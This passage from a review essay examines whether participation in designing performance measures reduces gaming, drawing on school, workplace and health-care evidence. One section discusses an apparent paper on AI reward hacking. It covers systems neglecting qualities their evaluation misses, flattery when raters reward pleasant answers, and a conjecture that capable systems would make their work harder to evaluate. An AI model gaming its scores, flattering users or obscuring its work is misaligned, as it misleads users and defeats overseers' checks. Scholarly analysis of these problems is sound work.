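Participation therefore helps when it adds criteria that matter and are hard to fake, but it can do harm when the added criteria are easy to fake, even if everyone sincerely wants what they describe. Patients can say whether brevity matters but may not know about the attachment, so a process that consults only them could produce good criteria but poor ways of checking them.

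### AI systems under limited evaluation

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI. They assume that the quality of an answer has many dimensions, that any evaluation covers only some of them, that training affects what the system does, and that the system has limited resources. They conclude that reward hacking will persist under any training method, because the system will always devote too few resources to what the evaluation misses.

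Wang and Huang describe the system's behaviour as if it followed a mixture of the score and the developer's real goal, where the score's share is λ (lambda), a number between 0 and 1. A quality outside the score keeps only 1 − λ of its proper weight, while a quality inside the score always keeps more. They call the weight a quality gets divided by the weight it should have a distortion index, and they suggest developers estimate it before releasing a system. For example, if raters reward pleasant answers more than the developer would want, the index for pleasing the user may be above 1, and the developer should expect flattery.

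The proof shows that some loss is unavoidable, but it can be small. Suppose the leaflet's score counts only completeness and λ is one half. The three qualities then have weights of 1, ½ and ½, and effort splits 8, 2 and 2. The resulting value is 5.66, which is 6% below the best possible.

Wang and Huang also argue that covering more qualities makes lowering λ more worthwhile, and vice versa. The leaflet example suggests the opposite, that a fuller list of criteria matters most for a system or person that would otherwise ignore the goal. For a writer who cares only about the score, adding correctness to a score for completeness raises the value from 3.46 to 4.90. When λ is one half, the same addition raises it only from 5.66 to 5.77.

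A further assumption is that when an AI system uses tools, such as a search engine or a calendar, each tool can go wrong by itself and many pairs of tools can go wrong in combination. If every pair matters, 10 tools create at least 55 things to check and 100 tools create at least 5,050. An evaluator who can run five checks per tool covers up to 50 of the 55, but only up to 500 of the 5,050. Wang and Huang conclude that coverage shrinks towards zero as developers add tools, unless spending on evaluation grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. This argument counts all unchecked combinations equally, but some may matter more than others, so 10% coverage need not mean that 90% of the value is at risk. Users might help by saying which combinations they rely on.

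One reply is that a judge could give a single overall mark to everything the system did. The score that produced the best leaflet was a single number, and it worked because all three qualities went into it. An overall mark can work in the same way if the judge notices every quality that matters, though it is harder to tell whether the judge does. Wang and Huang therefore go too far in claiming that a single number gives the system only one dimension of feedback and so leaves nearly everything unchecked.

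Wang and Huang conjecture that a sufficiently capable system would start producing work that is harder to evaluate, in addition to neglecting unscored qualities. They give only a partial argument for this. If they are right, the same list of criteria could work for one system and fail for a more capable one.

### What these models take for granted

The leaflet example assumes that everyone agrees on what makes a good leaflet. A newly diagnosed patient may want every detail, while someone who has had the illness for years may want only the dose. A score that is complete for one has the wrong weights for the other, and arithmetic can't determine whose weights to use.

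A writer who learns to write concisely keeps the skill for the next leaflet, but one who relies on the attachment trick has to repeat it every time. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) shows that this lowers the long-run effort of real improvement, multiplying it by 1 − βγ. Here β reflects how much a person cares about the future and γ how much of an improvement lasts, and both are between 0 and 1. If real brevity takes three times as much effort as faking it and both numbers are 0.9, its long-run effort falls to 0.57 times that of faking, so a well-designed score could reward it. If both are 0.8, the figure is 1.08 and no score will work.

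The most important omission is that people's motives can change, because each of these models fixes in advance how much the worker or system cares about the goal. Suppose the writer cares only about a score for completeness, and being invited to help choose the criteria lowers λ from 1 to one half. The value of the leaflet would rise from 3.46 to 5.66 even if the meeting left the score unchanged. The writer's patients would gain more from this than from adding correctness to the score, and supporters of participation hope for this effect. A large bonus might have the reverse effect if it led a conscientious writer to think only about the score. We can use the models to calculate how much such a change would be worth, but only experiments with people can show whether taking part causes it.

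## Does taking part make people less likely to game? Experiments in schools and workplaces

In several experiments, researchers gave some people a say in how others would judge their work and compared them with people who had no say. Most of these experiments measured performance but not gaming, because it is easier to count the teachers present in a school than the false entries in its records. In the one experiment on participation that counted false reports, people with a say lied more often. However, they had chosen only the level of their targets, and they knew that nobody could catch them lying.

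### A scorecard trial in Uganda

Many teachers in Ugandan primary schools miss work. In *Management and motivation in Ugandan primary schools*, Zeitlin, Bategeka and colleagues (2011) tested whether a school's own community could improve matters by keeping a scorecard, a short list of things to check each term. They randomly assigned 100 rural government schools to three groups. In 30 schools the community used a standard card, in another 30 it designed its own, and the 40 control schools had no card.

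Officials and two development organisations helped the researchers write the standard card, which covered eight themes, including school finances, pupils' health, and whether teachers were present. The other 30 schools started from an almost blank form. Everything else was meant to be the same for both groups. Local education staff ran a three-day programme at each school. On the first day, a general meeting of managers, staff and parents elected a committee of 11 people, who then received two days of training. The committee normally had three teachers, three parents, three school management representatives, the head teacher and someone to speak for the pupils, so the people being scored worked on the card with the people affected. Each member visited the school at least once a term and filled in a copy of the card. The committee then agreed on a single version, sent it to the district education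 office and discussed it with parents, but the result did not affect anyone's pay.

The researchers judged the schools by separate checks rather than by their cards, so a school could not do well just by filling in its card generously. In November 2010, about a year after the training, they sent unannounced visitors to count pupils and teachers, and national examiners tested a group of pupils who had also sat a test in 2008.

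| Outcome | Effect of self-designed card | Effect of standard card | Probability of a gap this large if the cards worked equally well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils' test scores | +0.19 standard deviations | +0.08 standard deviations | 34% |
| Teachers present | +13.2 percentage points | +8.9 percentage points | 51% |
| Pupils present | +8.1 percentage points | about zero | 7% |

The gain in test scores would move a pupil from the exact middle of the range to about the 58th percentile. The effect on teachers was large too. Visitors to the control schools found only 51% of teachers present, partly because absences rise before the leaving exam in late November, so an extra 13.2 points cut absence by more than a quarter. (The report's summary gives the attendance effects as percentages, but they are percentage points.)

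The effects of the self-designed card were statistically distinguishable from zero, though only just for test scores, while those of the standard card mostly were not. This does not show that one card worked better than the other. The last column compares the two cards directly, and the gaps in test scores and teachers' presence could easily be due to chance. The evidence of a difference is stronger for pupils' attendance, where the probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance alone falls to about 3% once the researchers allow for each pupil's sex, age and earlier test score. iiG's *When does community monitoring improve school performance* (2011), a briefing from the research programme behind the trial, goes further and tells governments that monitoring works "only when communities can choose the criteria". The trial, with 30 schools in each group, was too small to establish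 that.

Many outcomes did not change detectably under either card, including how many pupils dropped out, how often committees met and how much parents contributed to buildings. Teachers who were at school did not spend more time teaching either. In the control schools, 76% of the teachers present were teaching when the visitor arrived. The estimate for schools with a self-designed card was about nine points lower, although this difference could be chance. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the share of all teachers who were both present and teaching rose from about 39% to 43%, much less than the rise in presence. This is more likely to be because some teachers hadn't started their lessons, as most visits took place early in the day, than because of gaming. No bonus was at stake, and pupils' scores rose.

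### What the committees chose to track

Zeitlin and colleagues collected 24 of the self-designed cards, which covered an average of 5.75 issues each. Housing for staff was the most common issue, and many cards held parents responsible for supporting their children's learning. Only 17% of the self-designed cards tracked teachers' absence or lateness, although every standard card did.

The topic most awkward for teachers largely disappeared, as critics of participation might have predicted, since four of the 11 people on a typical committee were teachers or the head teacher. The researchers offer more charitable explanations. People in remote schools usually blame teacher absence on the lack of housing nearby, so a committee that tracks housing may be addressing the cause. The trainers had also encouraged committees to frame problems constructively and avoid assigning blame.

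Teachers' presence rose at least as much where few cards tracked it as where all of them did, so better measurement can't explain the improvement. Neither can better housing, because parents contributed no more to staff housing than before. Zeitlin and colleagues think that designing the card got teachers and parents to cooperate. Teachers have more reason to turn up if the children will be there and have done their homework, and parents have more reason to send their children if the teacher will be there.

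At the end of their training, the committee members also played a public-goods game for money, which economists use to measure how far people will give up their own gain for the group's. *School-based Management in Ugandan Primary Schools* (Kabay, 2020) gives the rules. Each player chose between a personal account, which paid that player 5,000 shillings, and a school account, which paid every player 1,000 shillings. If 11 people all chose the school account, each would receive 11,000 shillings, compared with 5,000 if they all chose the personal one. But a player would earn 4,000 more by switching to the personal account, whatever the others did.

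Members who had designed their own card chose the school account more often than those who had received the standard one. They made this choice before anyone had used a card, so the difference must have come from the training days, when one group wrote its own criteria and the other learned to use someone else's. *How Does Community Monitoring Improve School Accountability* (2012), a seminar summary from the Center for Global Development, reports that Zeitlin and his co-authors concluded that better coordination explains why the self-designed cards did more for schools.

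This is the best evidence so far that taking part can change what people care about, which the models of gaming treat as fixed. But it isn't direct evidence about gaming. Someone who cares enough about a school to give up 4,000 shillings for it might also inflate its records to help it, particularly if funding depended on them.

### A second look at self-designed cards

From 2016 to 2019 Elevate, an organisation that runs scorecards in Ugandan schools, tried the self-designed version again. Kabay reports no effect on teacher or pupil attendance. But fewer pupils dropped out (6.24%, against 9.84% in control schools), and fewer moved to another school (16%, against 20%). Teachers in schools with a scorecard were again more likely to choose the school account in the game. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Collective Action of School Leaders during Coronavirus Pandemic* also mentions more cooperation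 among head teachers at the end of the study, but gives no attendance figures.

These results weaken the explanation that Zeitlin and colleagues prefer. If cooperation brought teachers to school in the first trial, more cooperation should have had a similar effect in the second. Among the other effects, attendance improved only in the first trial and dropout only in the second, which makes it harder to be confident in either.

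One possible reason is that teachers' presence in the later study was already 75% at the start, which left much less absence to reduce than in 2010. It reached 88% by the end. Kabay warns that the two studies differed in significant ways. The later one also had no standard card for comparison, so even its good results can't show that choosing the criteria mattered, because any form of monitoring might have had the same effect on dropout.

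Broader evidence gives little reason to expect large effects from handing control to local people. Kabay cites a 2016 review that collected 19 estimates of how local school management affects learning in low- and middle-income countries. Five were clearly positive, one was clearly negative, and the other 13 could not be distinguished from zero.

### What happened when a bonus depended on the report

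The scorecard trials avoided the main cause of gaming by attaching no money to the scores. *Pay for Locally Monitored Performance* (Cilliers, Kasirye and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial that did use money. Head teachers in Ugandan primary schools reported their teachers' attendance, and in some randomly chosen schools, bonuses depended on these reports.

In schools with the bonus, actual attendance rose by 9 percentage points and reported attendance by 15, compared with schools where head teachers reported without a bonus. The six-point difference is what one would expect if some head teachers had begun to exaggerate. Cilliers and colleagues still conclude that the bonus did more good than harm, and estimate that it reduced the rate of mistaken policy decisions by 7 points. The four-hour target in English emergency departments also led to both real improvement and inflated figures.

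The head teachers had not chosen what to report, so the trial doesn't test whether they would have reported more honestly on a measure they chose themselves. It does show that the scorecard trials reveal little about behaviour under financial pressure, even in the same country and on the same kind of measure.

Giving local people control over rewards has not obviously helped either. Zeitlin and colleagues cite earlier experiments that gave head teachers or school committees money to reward teachers as they saw fit, and teacher absence did not change. Unlike the Ugandan committees, these head teachers and committees controlled part of the incentive formula.

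### Participation or persuasion

A manager who wants staff to accept a measure could also design it alone and then explain why it is good, which researchers call "tell and sell". Comparing this with participation is useful because both give staff the reasons for a measure, but only participation gives them power over it.

Kleingeld, van Tuijl and Algera (2004), in *Participation in the design of performance management systems*, studied technicians who serviced photocopiers for a Dutch supplier. They compared two ways of introducing a new performance management system, with staff participation or by "tell and sell", against a control condition. The technicians then received feedback on their own results. The researchers argue that participation is more effective than tell and sell when the issue is sensitive and important, provided it is formal, long-term and direct and gives staff a high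 degree of influence, which would rule out a single meeting to discuss a draft.

The study looked at performance and was quasi-experimental, so technicians were not randomly assigned to conditions and the groups may have differed from the start. Groen and colleagues, whose survey of employees and managers gave participation only weak support, complain that researchers in this field attribute such results to changes in employees' behaviour without investigating those changes. This matters for gaming because a technician who helps design a measure learns what raises it. Some of that knowledge leads to better repairs and some may lead only to better scores, and either could raise the performance figures.

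### Choosing the strategy behind the measures

Surrogation is easier to study than cheating in one respect, because people have less reason to hide it. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* linked choosing a strategy, but not merely deliberating about it, to less surrogation. From this result, Choi, Hecht and Tayler infer that making the choice seems both necessary and sufficient for the effect.

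"Necessary" seems too strong, given their own earlier work. In *Lost in translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) found in two experiments that managers were also less inclined to treat a measure as the strategy when their pay depended on several measures of it. An employer could base pay on several measures without consulting anybody. A manager who sees customer satisfaction through a survey, a count of complaints and the rate of repeat orders would find it hard to mistake any one of them for satisfaction itself.

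### Lying about a target of one's own

Sawada and Taguchi (2022), in *Unintended Consequences of Budget Participation and Performance Misreporting*, measured how often people lied about their performance when lying was easy. In December 2020 they recruited 378 full-time workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs. Each person played an employee who had 90 seconds to drag as many of 40 on-screen sliders as they could to the middle of their range, and then told a fictitious boss how many they had finished. Four paid rounds followed a practice round. Everyone received $2, plus 50 cents for each round in which their reported number met the target.

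The boss let 192 participants choose a target between 30 and 35 sliders. The other 186 received a target of 32, close to the average of 31.57 in the group that chose. The researchers wanted most people to fail, so they set a range that 80% to 90% of people had missed in a trial run. The range also prevented budgetary slack, because nobody could propose an easy target such as 20. Participants read in the instructions that the boss would not know the true number and would not detect a lie.

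People missed the target in 1,108 of the 1,512 rounds. Sawada and Taguchi excluded 35 of these, in which people had reported less than they achieved. In the rest, people who had picked their own target overstated their results 77.7% of the time, compared with 56.2% for those with an imposed target. They also exaggerated by more, on average claiming 42% of the maximum possible overstatement, compared with 31% for the others. For example, someone who finishes 20 sliders can add at most 20, so a claim of 30 is 50% of the maximum overstatement.

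People who chose their target actually completed 20.1 sliders per round and the others completed 19.4, a small difference that could easily be chance. The first group reported 28.7 and the second reported 26.4. A boss who saw only the reports would have concluded that participation added 2.3 sliders per round, when it added at most 0.7. The average payments imply that people who chose their target collected the bonus in about 64% of rounds and the others in about 49%. Across both groups, people truly reached the target in 27% of rounds.

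Sawada and Taguchi nevertheless conclude that participation improved performance indirectly, by making people feel that the process was fair. Their evidence is doubtful because they report an indirect effect of 0.017 sliders with a 95% confidence interval from 0.247 to 0.752. An estimate should lie inside its own interval, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

The result on lying holds up better, though the experiment has several flaws. The researchers describe the assignment as random, but they ran the sessions with self-chosen targets first so that they could match the imposed target to them. They also excluded people who failed a test of the instructions, which removed 25 of the 211 people with an imposed target and only 2 of the 194 who chose their own. Even if all 25 had missed the target and lied in every round, the rate of overstatement in their group would have risen only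 from 56% to about 63%. The main statistical test also counts up to four rounds by the same person as separate evidence. Correcting for this could at most halve the test statistic for the size of the exaggeration, from 5.1 to about 2.6, which would still pass the usual threshold of about 2.

Some of the gap in lying may reflect how far people fell short of their targets. People lied in 91% of the rounds in which they fell furthest short, and in 45% of those in which they came closest. When people who had chosen their own target missed it, they tended to miss by more, finishing 12.7 sliders on average, compared with 14.7 in the other group. But in rounds with mid-sized shortfalls, people with a self-chosen target still exaggerated considerably more, so the size of the shortfall doesn't explain the whole gap.

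Sawada and Taguchi had expected the opposite result. They reasoned, as supporters of participation do, that people who set a goal feel responsible for it and therefore report honestly. They later suggested that feeling responsible had instead made people so keen to reach their target that they lied. Their figures support only part of this explanation. In the middle range of shortfalls, people who felt more responsible were less likely to lie in both groups. The link was only about a third as strong among those who had chosen their target, so responsibility seems to have restrained them much less.

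Some features of the experiment made honesty unusually hard to encourage. Groen and colleagues expect employees to repay fair treatment, but these participants had a fictitious boss. The case for ownership also depends on people accepting the purpose of a measure, and moving sliders to the middle of a screen has no purpose. Lying did not obviously harm anyone in the experiment, whereas colleagues and parents may notice if a teacher records a false figure. People might lie less in a workplace with real relationships, and the difference between the groups would possibly be smaller.

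Yet the experiment held fixed the things that critics say matter most. Pay was the same, no one could be caught, and the targets were about equally hard. If taking part by itself made people more honest, the experiment should have shown some sign of it.

### The missing experiment

The Ugandan committees chose what to track, had no money at stake and had to agree on a scorecard with people who knew the school. The online workers chose a number from a narrow range, could earn a bonus by lying and worked alone. Any of these differences could explain why participation looks helpful in one case and harmful in the other.

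A better test would give some teachers power over the measure and impose it on others, attach a bonus in half of each group, and check the reports against unannounced visits. Cilliers and colleagues varied the bonus, and Zeitlin and colleagues varied who designed the card. Until someone combines the two, the case that participation reduces gaming rests on settings where people had little to gain from gaming.

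| Study | What people chose | Who chose | What was at stake | Effect | Gaming measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeitlin and colleagues | Issues on a school scorecard | Committees of teachers, parents and managers | No pay; results went to parents and the district office | Better attendance and test scores than in control schools; no clear advantage over a standard card except in pupils' attendance | No |
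| Kabay | Issues on a school scorecard | Local people, including parents and teachers | Monitoring by the community | No change in attendance; less dropout | No |
| Cilliers and colleagues | Nothing; head teachers only reported attendance | Nobody | Bonuses in some schools | Actual attendance up 9 points, reported attendance up 15 | Yes, by comparing reports with actual attendance |
| Kleingeld and colleagues | Design of a performance management system | Photocopier technicians | Feedback on each technician's results | The researchers favour participation over tell and sell | No |
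| *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* | A strategy | Managers | Work within a set of measures that reflect the strategy | Less surrogation; no such effect from deliberation | Surrogation only |
| Sawada and Taguchi | A target between 30 and 35 | Online workers | 50 cents a round, with no chance of getting caught | Overstatement in 77.7% of missed rounds, against 56.2% | Yes |

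## Health care: imposed, self-selected and jointly designed measures

Health services have differed widely in who chooses the measures. Ministers imposed targets on English hospitals, while British general practitioners (GPs) negotiated theirs. Medicare let American doctors choose from a menu, and a group of Dutch practices designed a bonus scheme with the insurers that paid for it. Researchers have found some evidence of gaming under all four arrangements, though they have looked much harder for it in some than in others.

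### Imposed targets for English hospitals

The four-hour limit in emergency departments was one of about 50 kinds of target used in the star ratings of English NHS trusts. Central government set the priorities, and from 1998 it signed public service agreements with each ministry. *Learning From the European Experience of Using Targets to Improve Population Health* describes these agreements as specific objectives, each with a measurable target and a deadline. About ten of these applied to health care, according to Bevan and Hood, and a unit that reported to the prime minister monitored two or three health targets especially closely.

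The rating formula gave most weight to a few key targets. According to *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, in the last year of ratings for ambulance trusts, a trust received two penalty points for underachieving on a key target and six for significantly underachieving. A trust with four points got one star, and a trust with six got none. Significantly underachieving on one key target, or underachieving on three, therefore left a trust with no stars, however well it did elsewhere.

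Waits for planned treatment fell sharply. According to *Space, place and (waiting) time*, the government promised in 2000 to cut the longest wait for a hospital admission from about 18 months to six by the end of 2005, tightening the limit in stages. By the end of March 2003, official figures showed almost nobody in England waiting more than 12 months, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Governments in those three countries did not use star ratings, and reported waits there had generally not improved. Bevan and Hood treat this as a natural experiment. A later review by Prang, Maritz and colleagues (2021), *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals’ performance*, includes another study with a comparison group, in which the number of patients waiting between nine and 12 months fell by 67%.

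Hospitals achieved some of this improvement by treating people who had waited longest ahead of people with more urgent needs, because the targets set a maximum wait regardless of how ill a patient was. *Space, place and (waiting) time* cites research that found little increase in the total amount of hospital treatment. Bevan and Hood also cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its intensive care for adults.

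Evidence of gaming came from surveys and audits. In surveys by the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union, members described hospitals that drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials measured emergency waits. In 2001 the National Audit Office reported that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patients' records. Outside pressure exposed five of these cases, and the trusts themselves identified the other four. Three trusts had been doing it for about three years or more, so they must have started before the first star ratings. In 2002 the Audit Commission, another public auditor, made spot checks at 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 of them and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three.

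The known false records are too few to explain the whole gap between England and the rest of the UK. But spot checks at 41 trusts cannot show how many other false records went undetected.

### Gaming that shows in the recorded times

New Zealand introduced a similar target in 2009, which required 95% of patients to leave the emergency department within six hours. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) looked for gaming in the times that four hospitals recorded between 2007 and 2012, so it did not depend on anyone admitting to it.

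One of their tests uses the last digit of each patient's recorded length of stay in minutes. If staff record times honestly, each last digit should be equally likely, so about 10% of stays between 360 and 369 minutes should last exactly 360. At one hospital the share peaked at 24% in 2011, presumably because staff recorded some patients who left a few minutes after the 360-minute limit as leaving exactly on it.

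Another test compares the share of admitted patients who left in the last 15 minutes before the limit with the average for the 15-minute periods on either side. If 9% left just before the limit, and 4% and 2% in the neighbouring periods, the spike is 9 − 3 = 6 percentage points. In 2009 three of the hospitals had no visible spike and the fourth had a small one. By 2012 three had spikes of around 4 points and one had more than 8. A spike is weaker evidence than the digits, because staff may really have hurried to finish on time. But hospitals had also begun to move patients who were close to the limit into short-stay units, where their time no longer counted towards it.

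The target did some good at first. At the hospital that started lowest, the share of patients who left within six hours rose from 55.5% to 97.8%. Tenbensel and colleagues conclude that gaming increased after hospitals had made the real improvements, when they were still under pressure and their short-stay units had grown.

Tenbensel and colleagues also drew on 68 interviews with managers and clinicians, some of whom brought up gaming without being asked about it. High levels of gaming seemed to reflect the strategies of senior managers more than the motives of frontline staff. If so, giving nurses and doctors a say in the target would have done little unless it also changed what their managers wanted. The researchers recommend independent checks on the recorded times, which would work no matter who had set the target.

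### A contract negotiated with general practitioners

The Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF) gave the scored parties far more influence. It began in 2004 as part of a new national contract for the UK's general practices, and the BMA negotiated that contract with representatives of the health service. The QOF had 146 indicators, covering the care of ten chronic diseases, the organisation of the practice and patients' experience. According to Custers and colleagues, a practice could use it to add up to 25% to its basic income, and the scheme cost more than £2 billion in total. *Tougher the Better* (2014) explains that the rest of a practice's pay combined a fixed amount per patient with allowances and fees for particular services.

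Each indicator is worth a number of points. For most clinical indicators, payment rises in a straight line between a lower and an upper threshold. If the thresholds are 40% and 90%, for example, a practice that gives the right care to 65% of its eligible patients earns half the points. A practice that reaches 90% earns all the points and receives no more for treating the remaining 10%.

Officials had budgeted for practices to earn about 75% of the points in the first year, but practices earned about 91%. Critics of participation would see this as budgetary slack, because doctors' representatives had an incentive to negotiate thresholds that their members could easily reach. But the government's negotiators accepted those thresholds, perhaps because they had little reliable information about how good care already was. Custers and colleagues note the general problem that much of the money for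 such bonuses can go to people who already met the standard.

In their review of pay-for-performance schemes, *Systematic review*, Van Herck, De Smedt and colleagues (2010) cite a UK study that followed care over several years and found improvements of 5% to 8%, after which performance levelled off. They add that the UK introduced its scheme everywhere at once and later had to correct the indicators, thresholds and payments nationwide.

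The framework's best-known loophole is exception reporting, which lets practices exclude patients from an indicator if, for instance, the treatment would harm them or they refuse it. Without this rule, a doctor could lose money by respecting a frail patient's wishes. But the rule also lets a practice raise its score without treating any more patients. Suppose a practice has 100 patients with high blood pressure, has controlled it in 63 of them, and needs 70% for full payment. If the practice excludes ten of the other 37, its score becomes 63 out of 90, or 70%.

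Researchers found signs of such gaming in the pattern of exclusions. *How Financial and Reputational Incentives Can Be Used to Improve Medical Care* (Roland and Dudley, 2015) cites a study in which practices selectively excluded patients for whom they had not earned the full payment the year before. There seems to have been little gaming overall. Van Herck and colleagues report an estimate that practices wrongly excluded 0.87% of patients. In the example above, wrongly excluding one patient in 100 would raise the score only from 63% to 63.6%. However, an average can hide a few practices that exclude many patients.

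Tougher thresholds may make the problem worse. Pape, Huckvale and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of ‘Stretch’ Targets for Cardiovascular Disease Management*, studied a local scheme that paid practices extra for reaching higher thresholds than the national ones. Practices reached the targets significantly more often, but did so by excluding more patients. Some of these exclusions may have been sensible, since a stricter blood pressure target suits fewer people. Even so, the scheme's figures overstated how much care had improved.

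Patients took no part in negotiating the contract, and it seems to have become harder for them to get something they valued, a prompt appointment with their own doctor. Patients reported this in the UK study that Van Herck and colleagues cite. The study also found that improvement in some unrewarded aspects of care for asthma and heart disease slowed after the rewarded measures had levelled off. Doctors and the health service had agreed on a long list of criteria, but neither had the same reasons as patients to worry about what the list left out.

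The process became less of a direct bargain from 2009, when the National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments, began recommending indicators and the negotiators decided which to adopt. Gillam and Steel (2012) declare in *Impact of Pay-for-Performance in the UK* that they sat on NICE's advisory committee for the framework, so some of the people who evaluated the scheme also helped to shape it.

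The framework now matters less to practices' finances. Its share of their income has ranged from 25% down to 8% since 2004, according to *General practice characteristics associated with pay for performance*. Scotland dropped it in 2016. England kept it in 2025–26, but the NHS retired 32 indicators and moved much of their funding to indicators for preventing heart disease and stroke.

### Choosing from Medicare's menu

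Medicare let doctors choose measures individually instead of negotiating them collectively. Its Merit-based Incentive Payment System, introduced in 2017, gives about 880,000 clinicians scores that raise or lower their payments two years later. Medicare writes the list of measures and sets the formula. When Roberts, Song and colleagues published *Changes in Patient Experiences and Assessment of Gaming Among Large Clinician Practices* (2021), a practice could report any six of nearly 300 quality measures. Its score on each depended on how it compared with other practices that reported the same measure, so it had a strong incentive to choose measures on which it expected to beat them.

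Researchers struggle to tell whether practices do this, because nobody normally sees how the practices would have scored on the measures they left out. Roberts and colleagues got round the problem by studying two earlier Medicare programmes. From 2014, practices with at least 100 clinicians had to publish the results of a patient survey, which covered topics such as how well doctors communicated and how quickly patients got care. But each practice could choose whether the results also counted towards the quality score that affected its payments, as long as it included all 11 parts of the survey or none.

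The researchers divided 301 practices into fifths according to their first survey results. In the first year, before practices had seen their scores, 78.9% of the best-scoring fifth counted the survey, compared with 65.9% of the worst-scoring fifth, a difference that could be due to chance. Two years later, the figures were 96.3% and 67.9%. The gap had grown to 28.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.4 to 47.5) as practices learned how they were doing, and is much less likely to be due to chance.

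Critics of participation predict this kind of flattering choice, which involves no false records. Still, about two thirds of the worst-scoring practices counted the survey. Some may have thought it was right to count it. Others may not have known whether it would cost them money, since their payments also depended on other measures and on how other practices did.

Roberts and colleagues also examined whether the duty to publish the survey had improved patients' experience. They compared practices with 111 to 150 clinicians, which had this duty, to practices with 50 to 89, which did not. They used a separate Medicare survey with 21,738 respondents, so practices could not affect the comparison by choosing what to report. Between 2011–13 and 2015–16, patients' experience in the larger practices changed by 0.03 standard deviations less than in the smaller ones, a negligible difference (confidence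 interval −0.64 to 0.58). One standard deviation was only 1.6 points on a 100-point scale, so even the top of that interval would be an improvement of less than a point.

Taking away the choice of measures therefore doesn't guarantee better care. But practices only had to publish their results and could still keep poor ones out of the calculation of their pay, so the study doesn't show what would happen if every practice's pay depended on the same survey. Roberts and colleagues support ending the choice because, even if care stayed the same, a common set of measures would let patients compare practices and would stop some practices from collecting bonuses for work they already did well.

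Medicare has narrowed practices' choice of measures but has not ended it. Under the rules for 2025, a practice on the traditional route still picked six quality measures, including at least one that measured an outcome or another priority. Alternatively, it could pick four from one of the newer Value Pathways, which offer a shorter list for each specialty or condition. Before these pathways began, Roberts and colleagues warned that letting practices choose from a shorter list might not eliminate gaming. The patient survey became optional for all practices when the current system replaced its forerunners in 2017.

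### A Dutch bonus designed by the people it paid

In the south of the Netherlands, general practices and two health insurers jointly designed the measures and the incentive formula for a pay-for-performance program, which 65 practices joined. *Design choices made by target users for a pay-for-performance program* (Kirschner, Braspenning and colleagues, 2012) describes the design process, an adapted Delphi procedure in which participants answered a questionnaire, met to discuss the results and then answered it again. A first panel went through three rounds, 22 practices took part in a field test, and then a larger panel went through two more rounds.

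A clinical indicator needed more than 70% support to be included, and the panel decided everything else by simple majority. The insurers' representatives left most clinical indicators to the GPs but joined the discussion of the prescribing indicators, which they valued highly and the GPs had doubts about. The panel kept indicators on antibiotics but left out those on drugs that reduce stomach acid.

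| Part of the scheme | What the participants chose |
|---|---|
| Measures | 32 indicators of clinical care, 22 of practice management and 27 of patients' experience |
| Weights | Clinical care counts double; within each area, all indicators count equally |
| Standard for each indicator | The level that the lowest-scoring quarter of practices fall below |
| Level or improvement | Both, with the level of quality counting three times as much |
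| Payment | Seven levels, with no bonus at the lowest |
| Size | 5% to 10% of practice income on average |

Some of these choices fit what supporters of participation expect. The GPs thought communication with patients deserved more attention. The scheme gained four questions for patients that the standard questionnaire lacked, including whether patients could reach the practice by phone and whether they could get an appointment with their own doctor. In the UK, seeing one's own doctor promptly seems to have become harder under the negotiated scheme.

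Other choices protected the GPs. They wanted pay to depend only on what doctors did, such as carrying out a test, and not on patients' health afterwards. Their argument was fair, since health also depends on what patients do, but the formula then left out patients' health, which was the goal. Although the GPs said that patients should be more central, they gave clinical care twice the weight of patients' experience so that nobody would judge them on patients' opinions alone.

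Kirschner and colleagues noticed that the insurers would pay bonuses even if no practice improved, because the relative standard compared practices with one another. The whole group could therefore reduce its effort together, but each practice would still gain by doing slightly better than the rest. The researchers compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which people who would do well by cooperating are each tempted not to.

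The insurers kept more power than the voting rules suggest. After paying the first bonuses, they reopened the discussion, arguing that collecting the data would now take less work. The maximum bonus fell from €6.89 per patient to €2.88. This was partly because practice management would not be measured again for a while, but the maximum for the other two areas also fell, from €5.17 to €2.88. The GPs objected and the two sides never agreed, though the practices stayed in the scheme. Patients had no part in the design, which the researchers attribute to a lack of time. They had, however, earlier discussed the aims of the accreditation programme that supplied the initial indicators.

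*Assessment of a pay-for-performance program in primary care designed by target users* (2013) reported that, after a year, 60 practices had improved on indicators of the care doctors gave for every chronic condition. The improvements ranged from 7.9% for managing cardiovascular risk to 11.5% for asthma. Patients' experience also improved, but flu vaccination and cervical screening did not change significantly.

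Five indicators of patients' health also improved. The practices earned no bonus for these, so they come closer than the rewarded measures to a separate check on the goal. However, the study had no control group. Dutch care for chronic diseases may have been improving everywhere, and doctors may have begun to record more of what they already did. The practices had also volunteered. Even a control group without any bonus could not have shown whether the GPs' role in the design mattered, because any greater improvement in the bonus group might have come from the money.

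The participants still thought the scheme could be gamed, even though they had helped design it. *Experiences of general practices with a participatory pay-for-performance program* (Kirschner, Braspenning and colleagues, 2012) reports interviews at 29 practices, in which participants mentioned gaming and "tunnel vision" as unintended consequences. They also wanted fixed thresholds instead of relative ones, new indicators over time, and an independent audit. The interviews don't show how often gaming occurred, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that people lose interest in gaming a measure once they have helped create it.

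### Patients and a missing outcome in arthritis trials

Patients have had a clearer influence on the measures used in clinical trials. In the early 1990s, specialists in rheumatoid arthritis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the joints, agreed on a core set of outcomes that every treatment trial should measure. The set included the number of swollen and tender joints, pain, disability and blood tests for inflammation, but not fatigue.

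Ten years later, the international group behind these standards, Outcome Measures in Rheumatology (OMERACT), invited patients to one of its conferences. The patients told the specialists that fatigue was among the worst parts of the disease and that trials were ignoring it. Researchers then checked whether existing questionnaires could measure fatigue reliably, and in 2006 the group recommended that trials measure it alongside the core set.

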